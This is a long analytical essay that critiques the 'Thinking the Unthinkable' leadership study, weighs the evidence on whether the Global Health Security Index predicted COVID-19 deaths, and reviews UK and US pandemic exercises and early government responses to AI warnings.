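Gowing and Langdon write that there were advance signals of Crimea, Islamic State, Ebola and the fall in the oil price. But they do not identify any for oil, and earlier in the same report they say the price fell without apparent warning signs from Saudi Arabia. The refugee crisis is a better example of dismissed warnings. *Groupthink is depriving the West of vision* (Gowing and Langdon, 2016) says that the International Organization for Migration and another agency had warned of it, and that political leaders and officials dismissed both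 as too extreme to take seriously. Volkswagen is a poor example because people inside the company knew about the cheating, though they apparently had not considered that they might get caught.

### The nine phrases

"Being overwhelmed by multiple, intense pressures" and "cognitive overload and dissonance" both concern overload. One senior civil servant told the interviewers that he had no time even to dictate a memo on the outcome of a meeting. Overload would explain why a warning goes unread, but not why the World Health Organization rejected one, and some interviewees doubted the explanation altogether. One board chair, told about the civil servant's memo, replied, "That's silly!" Another chair had noticed an unwillingness to think about what could happen, but did not know whether people were keeping busy with other things or were too scared to look. "Dissonance" seems to mean the gap between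 the failings leaders admit in private and the confidence they show in public, which has more to do with denial than with a lack of time.

Five of the phrases describe conformity and the fear of standing out. On "institutional conformity," a senior public servant said that managers, officials and military officers "advance by doing the conventional very well." "Groupthink" has a looser meaning here than in Irving Janis's work. One former official described colleagues who "all reinforce each other" and dismiss dissenters as cranks. "Risk aversion" affects even companies' lists of what could go wrong, since, according to a senior figure in safety regulation, "everybody wants to see green lights on risk registers." On "reactionary mind-sets," a retired public servant described people who "want no change and want to keep their position."

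The last of the five, "fear of career limiting moves," has the most vivid examples. British civil servants who are uncomfortable with a minister's request can ask for a written instruction, which puts the matter on record. A former senior Treasury official said that asking for one can end a career. A very senior diplomat who had correctly expected a crisis with Russia was repeatedly told to "pipe down," went directly to ministers instead and got "a very fair hearing." In that case the obstacle was somewhere between the diplomat and the ministers, and reporting directly to the ministers was enough to get past it.

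Michael Ignatieff, a Harvard professor and former Canadian party leader, said that an official who warns of a disaster that never comes faces a huge penalty, and that "Our systems don't reward Cassandras." Another interviewee thought that people with permission to think the unthinkable would sound "slightly bananas" nine times out of ten. If one such warning in ten comes true, an official who cares only about promotion should speak up only if the credit for being right is more than nine times the damage from being wrong. The organization might want to hear about the danger even if it were much less likely, because it would suffer most of the loss if disaster struck.

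A former European minister added that it is rare for one person to have a clear idea that everybody else is wrong. More often, the minister said, "people who are wondering, are careful about wondering about it publicly." If so, career fear not only silences finished warnings but also stops people from discussing a vague doubt with colleagues who might have turned it into a warning or shown that it was baseless.

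The last two items on the list are "wilful blindness" and "denial." Aron Cramer, who runs the company network Business for Social Responsibility, said that leaders explain away facts that would force them to act against their own interests. The interviewers think the same thing happened before the financial crisis of 2008. But a senior analyst of that crisis told them that people in the City of London "weren't remotely in denial" and would readily agree that things were getting "racy." They expected to get out before the crash. A banker who reasons this way has imagined the crash and expects it, but keeps lending because the profits last until it arrives. His mistake is to assume he can get out before everyone else, and asking him to think harder about the crash would not correct it.

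### Unthinkable or unpalatable

Gowing and Langdon borrow the term "black swan" for an event that nobody sees coming, and "black elephant" for a danger that everyone knows about and nobody deals with. So many of their interviewees, especially those from public service, described black elephants that they began to question their own title and decided that "Thinking the Unpalatable" was, on balance, the better description of their cases. A leading economist likewise told them that claiming nobody saw an event coming is very different from claiming that the people who needed to act "didn't hear it, didn't want to hear it."

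A former diplomat said that a prudent minister puts off a decision until "the last safe moment," because deciding earlier could have unpalatable consequences, and sometimes misjudges when that moment is. Waiting has advantages, since many dangers pass on their own, but the last safe moment is hard to judge when a danger grows quickly. If an outbreak doubles every three weeks, a minister who waits nine weeks for better information will face eight times as many cases.

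The correction fits the bankers and the minister well, but not everything on the list. The European officials who found the refugee agencies too extreme apparently did not believe them. They may have disbelieved the warnings because the consequences were so unwelcome, but interviews held months later cannot show whether that was the reason. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that before Russian forces arrived in Syria in 2015, the signals from Russia had pointed to limited involvement, an estimate that proved wrong. The nearest thing to an unthinkable event is the harm that the Zika virus did to unborn children. Sarah Gilbert, a vaccine researcher at Oxford, explained that hardly anyone had been interested in a vaccine because the illness was so mild, and that scientists had only recently learned it could cause anything worse. This is close to what Arthur C. Clarke originally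 meant by a failure of imagination, because the decisive fact was missing.

### Problems with the evidence

Gowing and Langdon argue that the conformity that earns people promotion later stops them from recognizing unwelcome possibilities. This is plausible, but nearly all their evidence comes from people who had been promoted. To test it, a researcher would need to follow conformists and dissenters through their careers and compare how well each group anticipated trouble once in charge. It would also have been useful to compare the interviewees with leaders who were not surprised by the annexation of Crimea or the fall in the oil price.

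One example in the interview report complicates its argument. In late 2014, General Sir Nick Carter, the new head of the British Army, set out to change its leadership culture, which the report saw as a risk to his career. But according to F4 Group's *Thinking The Unthinkable*, a speaker agency's page about the project, he was due to become Chief of the Defence Staff in June 2018. One promotion does not refute the argument, and a general can be unconventional more easily than a captain can. But the interview report also gives much weight to the single case of Antony Jenkins, whom Barclays fired after less than three years of trying to reform the bank.

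The interviewees also had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Leaders can take comfort in thinking that the world changed too fast for anyone to keep up, and the report largely accepts this explanation, stating that leadership "has not necessarily failed" by the standards that took people to the top. When interviewees assigned blame, they often blamed somebody else. Board chairs complained about middle managers, officials about bullying ministers, and a 27-year-old about the generation above him. Their statements are more convincing where people with different interests agree. For example, chief executives and civil servants separately described strong pressure to conform inside their own institutions.

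The two interviewers were experienced journalists, and the sixty leaders who talked to them might not have talked to an academic, but the pair already had a thesis. Gowing had published a study in 2009 on how digital media were making institutions more fragile, which is also one of the main themes of the interim report. Some of the interview questions were also leading. The pair asked executives whether the two of them were right to be "staggered" at how narrow-minded and one-dimensional the corporate sector was, and they report that the answer was frequently yes. In HR magazine's *Leadership in a VUCA world*, Gowing recalled that when the interim findings came out, people wondered whether the pair had "been smoking something." He explained that most people were in denial, but if disagreement is treated as a sign of denial, no interview could count against the thesis.

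The interim report describes unthinkable events as increasingly common, but it does not count them. Several interviewees were unconvinced. "Wasn't it ever thus?" asked one business leader, and Ignatieff warned against believing that the surprises of the time were in any way distinctive. Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war surprised leaders long before smartphones and social media. The faster pace of change may have made such failures more frequent, but showing this would require a list of surprises from earlier decades.

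They also chose their events because those events had happened. The report cites the investor George Soros's January 2016 prediction that a "hard landing" for China's economy was practically unavoidable as further confirmation of how many unthinkables there were. China's economy kept growing that year and no global financial crisis followed, so executives who dismissed the prediction were right. The study's method provides no way to distinguish them from the officials who dismissed Médecins Sans Frontières.

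Gowing and Langdon call their remedies "untested thoughts with a certain random quality." Some came from practice. One investment bank held staff meetings standing up, with nobody at the head of a table, and several board chairs said they deliberately appointed one awkward member, although one warned that two or three would make a board dysfunctional. Other examples were discouraging. A 2004 inquiry into Britain's intelligence on Iraq had recommended structured challenge to prevailing views, but a senior member of the armed services said that people "weren't encouraged to red team." Germany's defense ministry had given up a planning staff that had existed for forty years and reported directly to the minister, and a German diplomat thought this would make civil servants less willing to disagree. Gowing and Langdon also see potential in management accounting principles from the Chartered Institute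 of Management Accountants, which paid for the research, but they concede that there is no clear evidence yet that the principles reduce conformity.

### The book and the later project

The full-length version, *Thinking the Unthinkable* (Gowing and Langdon, 2018), runs to 360 pages. It adds ten case studies of leaders who, according to F4 Group, had taken on change with some success, and it puts more emphasis on younger staff. By mid-2018 the project had become a social enterprise of seven people, including a qualitative researcher, and Langdon told HR magazine that a professor made sure the team analyzed its data properly. This addresses part of the complaint about the interim report. Hay Festival reports that at the book's launch the researcher Didi Ogede presented an analysis of the interviews in which the leading concerns were short-termism, confusion and fear.

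These three findings differ from the nine phrases. They do not include conformity, which *Thinking the Unthinkable* emphasizes, though leaders may not mention conformity as a concern even when it affects them. Langdon acknowledged at the launch that conformism among leaders was nothing new and said the question was how to adjust to much faster change.

The size of the study is also unclear. CSER's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, an August 2016 event page from a Cambridge research center, separates just over 60 interviews from conversations and conference sessions involving hundreds of people. Digital Podcast's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, the description of a later talk by Gowing, refers to 2,000 pages of transcripts from "several hundred interviews." The first 60 interviews averaged about 27 pages each, so 2,000 pages would cover only about 75 interviews of that length. The "several hundred"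 probably include much shorter conversations. According to Creative Bureaucracy Festival, the collection later passed 5,000 pages, including interviews with younger leaders. That would be enough for about 190 interviews of that length, which could support comparisons between age groups or between companies and governments.

*Thinking the Unthinkable* (2018), published on the British military website Wavell Room, is a junior army officer's review of the book. The book's case study of Carter suggests that his reforms produced the website and similar forums for younger soldiers. The reviewer replied that these groups arose because ambitious young people were frustrated and felt that nobody was listening to them. He also wondered whether all of Carter's senior staff had heard that he welcomed debate. A general may sincerely believe that he has made dissent safe while his subordinates have seen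 little sign of it, and interviewing only generals would not reveal this.

The list of unthinkables kept growing. *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a session at the 2018 Lennart Meri Conference, covered Brexit, Donald Trump, the MeToo movement, a data scandal at Facebook, a Russian nerve agent attack and the effect of AI on jobs. These have little in common except that they unsettled people in power. The opening of Gowing and Langdon's 2016 article says only that a majority could vote to leave, though HR magazine credits them with predicting the Brexit vote. Leaving was one of the two options on the ballot, so calling such an outcome unthinkable means that most people around the speaker thought it unlikely.

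### Officials and executives since 2020

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of these ideas than Crimea, because the United States had repeatedly warned that it was coming. *A War Foretold*, Silicon Curtain's commentary on The Guardian's reconstruction of those months, reports that Ukraine's leaders dismissed the warnings as "scaremongering." President Volodymyr Zelensky feared that public alarm would wreck the economy and bring down the country without Russia firing a shot. That makes the warning unpalatable in Gowing and Langdon's sense, but Zelensky feared for the country rather than his career, and an announcement could have done serious damage. Governments also had some reason to be skeptical because American and British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons, a precedent the commentary mentions as the "shadow of 2003."

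Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, agree with Gowing and Langdon that information is of little use unless the person who receives it sees its value and acts on it. But they see less change than Gowing and Langdon do. They argue that the fundamentals of warning have not changed, even though open sources and the publication of intelligence attracted much new interest in 2022.

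Experts who expected the invasion still misjudged what would follow. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes leading analysts as badly wrong about the strength of both armies and remarkably certain of their views. Many Western experts had expected Russia to win quickly. Reluctance to accept an unpalatable scenario is a poor explanation for this mistake, because a quick Russian victory was the more unwelcome outcome for Ukraine's supporters. Conformity among experts or an honest overestimate of Russia's forces might explain it better.

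CIPD's *Responsible business through crisis* draws on accounts from over 150 British chief executives, human resources directors and other leaders, in a three-year project that covered the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic and its aftermath. Accounts collected during a crisis have an advantage over those collected a year later, as with Crimea, because people have had less time to improve their memories. But the project was about responsible business and trustworthy leadership, so it is more useful for understanding how leaders behaved once the pandemic had arrived than why they had not prepared for one.

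Like Gowing and Langdon's work, a Cranfield University study of business leaders during the pandemic calls for more agility, although Cranfield presents it as something to balance against control, efficiency and innovation. The two differ most in their confidence about remedies. According to *Top business leaders share lessons from the COVID crisis in new report* (2021), organizations that adopt Cranfield's seven practices will become more resilient. Leaders who have just come through a crisis can describe what they did, but finding out whether it helped would require comparing their companies with others that faced the same crisis and responded differently.

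## Pandemic preparedness rankings and the record of COVID-19

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, and governments responded in very different ways. Researchers can therefore make comparisons that interviews with leaders cannot provide. They could also check the results against a ranking of countries' preparedness published about two months before China reported the first cases.

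### How the ranking worked

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) describes how the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, built the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Over a year, 110 researchers collected and checked answers to 140 questions about each country. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment," which includes political stability and government effectiveness. The researchers chose to use only public information, so undocumented capacities and secret weaknesses did not affect a country's score.

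The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average across all countries was 40.2, and the 60 high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The makers' main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared. For example, fewer than 5% of countries showed that they required a test of their emergency operations centers at least once a year.

Readers of a ranking can easily miss that conclusion, because the country in first place may still be unprepared. At a press briefing on February 26, 2020, President Donald Trump held up a chart of the results and pointed out that the United States was number one.

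In the individual categories, the United States ranked only 19th for its risk environment and the UK 26th, although the UK had the highest score in the world for rapid response. Iceland and New Zealand, which later did well against COVID-19, scored poorly for detection, ranking 104th and 107th.

### Early comparisons

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to May 15, 2020, and combined the four ranks. New Zealand, which had tied for 35th place on the index, did best. The United States came 32nd of the 36 and the UK 35th. The Netherlands, third on the index, came last. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to do worse, with a moderate correlation of 0.41.

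Some of the data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible. The UK's was 0.45% and Norway's 0.39%, presumably because neither country counted recoveries properly. This probably explains why Norway finished 26th despite having the 16th-lowest death rate. But the UK's record would not have looked good even with better recovery figures, because it had the fourth-highest death rate of the 36 countries.

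In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether countries rated as better prepared found their first cases sooner. Air travel from China explained most of the differences in timing, and the index explained very little more. Countries with higher scores reported slightly more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31), but the score did not predict deaths in a model that included the share of people aged 65 or over. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

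These studies also took their measurements partway through the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries for longer. In July 2020, countries with higher scores had higher reported death rates (a correlation of +0.52). By the end of that year there was no correlation, and by the end of 2021 it was strongly negative, as expected (−0.71). Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates of the group in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. The early results therefore partly reflected where the virus had struck first. But national income predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did, so the later correlation may mean only that richer countries coped better.

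Counting studies does not settle the dispute. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, found 12 studies that examined mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three found no link and three linked them to fewer deaths. One study counts twice because its result reversed over time. If most of the seven relied on reported deaths from the first months of the pandemic, they share the same weaknesses and should not count as seven separate pieces of evidence.

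### How age and missing deaths can reverse a correlation

Suppose Country A scores 75 on the index, Country B scores 35, and A's preparations work: 20% of people in A catch the virus, compared with 40% in B. In both countries, the virus kills 5% of infected people aged 65 or over and 0.1% of younger ones. But A has many more old people, and it records every death, while B records one in five.

| Per 100,000 people | Country A | Country B |
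|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Actual deaths | 216 | 118 |
| Reported deaths | 216 | 24 |
| Deaths expected at A's death rate for each age group | 216 | 59 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A person of any given age is twice as likely to die in Country B as in Country A. Yet Country A, which is better prepared, has almost twice as many deaths and nine times as many reported deaths, so a researcher comparing reported deaths would conclude that preparation had made things worse.

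The last row corrects for age and gives the right answer, but only because it uses B's actual deaths. With reported deaths, B's ratio would be 0.4. The researcher therefore has to estimate how many deaths B missed, and her result depends heavily on that estimate. If she thought B had recorded half its deaths instead of a fifth, the ratio would be 0.8, and Country A would look worse again.

Both problems affected the real data. A study in Zambia that tested people after death found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) examined 85 countries with several statistical methods and concluded that the reversed correlation came largely from older populations, earlier outbreaks and misclassified deaths in the official counts. Countries with higher scores also had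 fewer excess deaths not attributed to COVID-19.

### Tests using excess mortality

Excess mortality is the number of deaths, from any cause, above the number expected in a normal period, so it does not depend on how many people a country tests for the virus. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues (2021) compared excess mortality with parts of the index in 112 to 128 countries, at four points up to 500 days after each country's first case. Some of the researchers came from the organizations behind the index.

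The researchers tested the index's detailed indicators rather than its overall score. They started with all the indicators and repeatedly dropped the weakest until 12 remained, a procedure that tends to keep some by chance. They then added factors from outside the index, and some of these had the strongest links with deaths. After 500 days, islands had about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than other countries, other things being equal. Each extra point on a 100-point scale of freedom from perceived corruption was associated with 3.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000.

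Better scores on some of the index's indicators were associated with worse outcomes. Countries with better scores for political and security risk had more excess deaths, which Rose and colleagues attribute to better record-keeping. This is plausible, because even estimates of excess deaths depend on countries registering deaths. Countries without an estimate averaged 22.5 out of 100 for disease surveillance, compared with 57.9 for those with one, so the study also left out many of the least prepared countries.

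The result most favorable to the index came two years later, in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023). The study covered 183 countries and used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number the country would have had at American death rates for each age group, as in the last row of the table above. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure.

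After adjustment for national income, a 5-point higher index score was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. If the relationship is linear, a 30-point difference would correspond to a ratio 1.26 lower, which is large compared with the worldwide average of 1.79. The analysis mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, which could have reflected lessons from the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

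The United States was an exception. It ranked first on the index, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had a lower ratio. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that its risk environment was one reason, along with rules that varied by state, regulations that delayed testing and mixed public messages.

Three of the study's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, two worked at the Gates Foundation, and another, Jennifer Nuzzo, had been at the Johns Hopkins center that helped build the index. All eight declared no competing interests. They also reported that the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared when they replaced the Seattle estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

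The three sets of estimates differ most where records are worst. In countries that scored below 40, the Seattle estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. All three teams had to model deaths in countries with few records. The low estimates may rely too much on official counts, as Ledesma and colleagues argue. But if a model fills the gaps using signs of a weak health system, some of the correlation between its estimates and preparedness comes from the model itself.

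The result is also statistically weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Because the researchers tested 57 measures, they set a strict cutoff of p < 0.0009, and the income-adjusted result for the overall score has a p-value of 0.0015. (A correction that severe may be unfair to the overall score, which was the main thing they wanted to test.)

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found no such link in 177 countries up to September 2021, although they also used estimates from the Seattle institute. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those infected died, and adjusted for more background factors, including climate, body weight and smoking. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

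The early claim that preparation was associated with more deaths therefore looks like a mistake. Some evidence suggests that preparation reduced deaths, but this depends on which death count is accurate.

### What an index can predict

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics expect too much of these indices. An index is meant to find gaps in capacities that are necessary but not sufficient. A laboratory network saves lives only if a government decides to use it and people cooperate. Rose and colleagues similarly compare the index to an inspection of fire alarms, which cannot show whether people will leave the building when one goes off.

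This defense is a fair description of what the index measured, but it can be used to excuse any result. If every well-prepared country that did badly is said to have failed to use its capacity, no outcome can count against the index. The defense is stronger when someone can identify the specific capacity that a country left unused.

The United States had the world's highest score for detection, 98.2, but by mid-May 2020 it ranked 22nd in tests per person among the 36 countries in the study by Abbey and colleagues. Iceland, which scored 37.2, ranked first. American laboratories had the skill to test for the virus, but federal rules initially kept many of them from using their own tests. A low score could also be useful. Rose and colleagues cite media reports that New Zealand designed its strategy to avoid relying on the capacities in which it had scored poorly.

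Of the six categories, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with age-adjusted deaths (−0.59). Stoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the index captures resilience as well as preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues ran a separate regression for each category, so the result does not control for the other five, although Stoto and colleagues say it does. Countries with effective governments also tend to have better hospitals and laboratories, so the correlation does not show which of these saved lives.

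Comparing places within one country removes some of these difficulties, but it has not given a clear answer either. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, tested two American indices across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., in three periods of 2020. In the first period, states rated as better prepared had higher reported death rates. In the second, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality. He found no other significant associations.

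### Trust

Bollyky and colleagues found a much clearer pattern for trust. Countries where more people trusted their government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted," had fewer infections. Among middle- and high-income countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and about 40% for trust in other people.

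Trust may not be what lowers infection rates, because countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less inequality. A low-paid worker without sick leave may go to work with a cough even if he trusts the health ministry. Bollyky and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and the background factors in their model left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

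Studies within countries give this some support. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) links higher social trust, as measured in surveys before the pandemic, to lower mortality. However, *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that German states with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year but larger increases in the next two. Perhaps those states at first protected frail people who died later, so that trust delayed some deaths without preventing them.

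A government could foresee a pandemic in detail and still find that people ignored its advice because they didn't trust it, which makes failures of imagination harder to identify. A preparedness plan can allow for this, for example by paying people to stay at home, but only if planners think about how the public will behave.

### A plan for influenza

A public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett examined the pandemic planning of the UK, which had ranked second on the index. In 2019, many people at home and abroad believed the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world, a belief that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024) calls dangerously mistaken. Officials had concentrated on influenza, and Hallett said the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation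 for COVID-19 pandemic*). According to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the Inquiry thought better preparation might have reduced both deaths and economic damage.

Giving influenza priority was reasonable, as Hallett accepted, since it had caused four pandemics in the previous century or so. The bigger problem was that the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. So officials planned to treat the sick and cope with the dead, and gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or border controls. The assumption was easier to defend for influenza, which usually passes from one person to the next in about three days and leaves little time to trace contacts.

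Officials had also considered other diseases, but they expected any outbreaks to be small. The government's 2017 risk register estimated that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people in the UK and that another emerging disease could kill up to 100. The second estimate had some basis, since SARS, caused by an earlier coronavirus, killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and none in the UK. But SARS stayed small partly because governments worked hard to contain it, and because patients rarely infected others before they felt ill. British planners seem to have found the outbreak reassuring, although it was arguably a near miss.

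South Korea drew a different lesson from its 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and reformed its system. According to Rose and colleagues, it was one of the few countries with no excess mortality from COVID-19. They found that countries with experience of SARS or MERS had fewer excess deaths in the first 300 days, though the advantage faded by day 500. Their measure is crude because a single reported case counted as experience, so the UK and the United States qualified too. South Korea, by contrast, had lost 38 people to MERS, which had spread through its hospitals.

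The Inquiry also blamed groupthink, as Thomas (2024) reports in *Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic*. More specifically, it complained that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and did not challenge it, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. These complaints are more useful than the label "groupthink", because specialists who had all worked from the same influenza plan could agree honestly, without the pressure for agreement that Janis described.

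### What the exercises rehearsed

Both governments had practiced for a pandemic in the four years before COVID-19.

| Exercise | Scenario | What officials found | When the findings became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, UK, February 2016 | Travelers bring MERS to England | They needed enough protective equipment, and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for people exposed to the virus | 2021 |
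| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | The seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people | The country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic | 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion, United States, January to August 2019 | Influenza arrives from China and is expected to kill 586,000 people | Agencies were unsure who was in charge, money was short, and American manufacturers could not supply enough protective equipment | 2020 |

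Planners had imagined deaths on the scale of COVID-19. Thomas puts British deaths involving the disease at more than 235,000 by the end of 2023, within the range used in Cygnus. The United States lost more than a million people, about twice the number in Crimson Contagion. Before September 11, by contrast, Richard Clarke underestimated the toll when he warned of "hundreds" of deaths.

British officials had also imagined a coronavirus. But Exercise Alice covered an outbreak small enough for specialists to trace each contact, and Exercise Cygnus began when an influenza virus had already been spreading for weeks. Neither tested how the government would respond to a coronavirus spreading across the whole country.

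Nobody had planned for a lockdown either. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that the government had never assumed it might order people to stay at home for months, so his department had not worked out how to support the economy if it did. This is probably the best example of a failure to conceive in the British record. As a result, officials had to invent a wage-support program in days, which they managed to do.

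Other gaps were well known. Cygnus involved about 950 people and produced 22 detailed lessons, including doubts about whether care homes and other social services could cope with patients discharged from hospitals. By June 2020, officials had fully dealt with only eight. They had paused some of the work so they could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. That choice is understandable, because Brexit had a set date and nobody knew when the next pandemic would come. But the government had accepted the warning without setting a deadline for acting on it.

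Cygnus did lead to some preparation. Officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in March 2020. There was less time to act on the American exercise, Crimson Contagion. A draft report on it, marked not for disclosure, was circulating in October 2019, the same month the GHS Index ranked the United States first. Hospitals were already running short of masks when *The New York Times* described the draft in March 2020.

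The secrecy of these reports also helps explain the rankings. The index was based only on public information, so it could not reflect what Cygnus had found. It gave the UK the world's highest score for rapid response three years after UK officials had concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Publishing the report would have been embarrassing, but outsiders could then have asked each year how many of the 22 lessons had still not been acted on.

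Comparisons between countries don't show whether exercises save lives. Rose and colleagues found that countries with higher scores for exercising their plans had slightly more excess deaths, while Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link. Neither result is strong evidence, because the index gave only three possible scores for exercises and 73% of countries got zero. The score also didn't depend on whether a government had fixed the problems it found in an exercise.

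### Warnings in early 2020

By February 2020, officials could watch the pandemic develop and no longer had to imagine it. Hospitals in Wuhan were full, and by the end of the month the virus was spreading through northern Italy. In her second report, published in November 2025, Hallett concludes that the British response was "too little, too late" and calls February a lost month. She cites modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

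The number is uncertain, because it comes from a model and people had begun to change their behavior before the lockdown began on March 23. Hallett was also writing knowing the outcome. But officials knew enough at the time to see that a week's delay would roughly quadruple infections that double every three or four days. One reason to delay was that some advisers worried the public would tire of restrictions if they began too soon, but there was little evidence for this.

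In the United States, President Trump's own statements suggest a political explanation. On February 7, 2020, he told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than even a severe flu. Later that month, he told the public that the number of cases would soon be close to zero. In March, he told Woodward that he had wanted to play the danger down to avoid causing panic. He had therefore imagined the danger, and he appears to have believed in it.

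### Imagination, capacity and politics

Failure of imagination explains more of the British case than the American one. Britain's 2011 pandemic plan ruled out stopping a pandemic, so officials had no reason to build a large testing system or think through a lockdown, and they lost time doing both in early 2020. But much of the British failure came later in the four stages. Officials had considered coronaviruses and judged that any outbreak would be small. They had also accepted the findings of Exercise Cygnus but had not fully implemented most of its lessons.

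The American plans had the same bias toward influenza. But most of what went wrong would also have hurt the country in an influenza pandemic, including the shortage of masks, the confusion over who was in charge and the president's reluctance to alarm people. Crimson Contagion had already exposed the first two problems. More imagination would have done little to fix any of the three.

Nobody can measure exactly how much each of these causes contributed. Countries differed in their populations' ages, geography and luck as well as in their planning, and good planning was sometimes not enough. Vietnam kept its daily cases mostly in single digits until April 2021, but Goldschmidt notes that by September, after the more contagious delta variant arrived, it was recording more than 13,000 a day.

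Hallett recommended that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish the findings, and the governments of the UK responded to her first report in January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Exercise Pegasus followed that autumn. It used an invented enterovirus instead of influenza and began with the disease's first appearance, so ministers had to decide whether to try to contain it. This corrected the main omission in Cygnus, but the larger problem in 2016 was that officials did not finish the follow-up work, and the new scenario does not ensure that they will this time.

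## How governments responded to AI surprises

Officials had far less precedent to study for AI in April 2026 than they have when planning for a pandemic or an invasion. That month Anthropic, one of the labs developing the most capable AI models, announced a model that could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. American officials had by then been commenting publicly on warnings about AI for more than a year, so hindsight could not have influenced those comments. The private decisions that followed the announcement are harder to judge, because most of the details come from Anthropic or from unnamed people close to the company or the White House.

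### Official views in 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and three days later he issued his own order on AI policy. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that this change discarded a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' red-teaming, in which people attack a model to learn what harm it could do. Officials under Biden had therefore imagined models with dangerous abilities and designed a way to learn about them early.

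In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He argued that restricting AI would favor established companies and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations, according to the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Roll Call, 2025). He also conceded that safety concerns would not all "go out the window," a caveat that Hodges highlighted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). Vance was mostly arguing that the cost of regulation, the C in the rule p × L > C, was very high, not predicting that AI would stay harmless.

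David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, argued about how likely the feared scenario was. In August 2025, he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post. Sacks said the doomers had expected one model to improve itself so fast that it left all others behind and became a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were performing at similar levels, overtaking one another and developing different strengths. He allowed that this could change.

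That was fair evidence against the scenario he described. But it was irrelevant to whether competing models might each learn to break into computers, which competition could even speed up. In Barry Turner's terms, the runaway superintelligence may have been a decoy, a danger that drew attention away from a nearer one. Sacks also thought models needed heavy prompting and people had to check their output at every step. Eight months later, Anthropic's new model was finding security flaws with almost no human direction.

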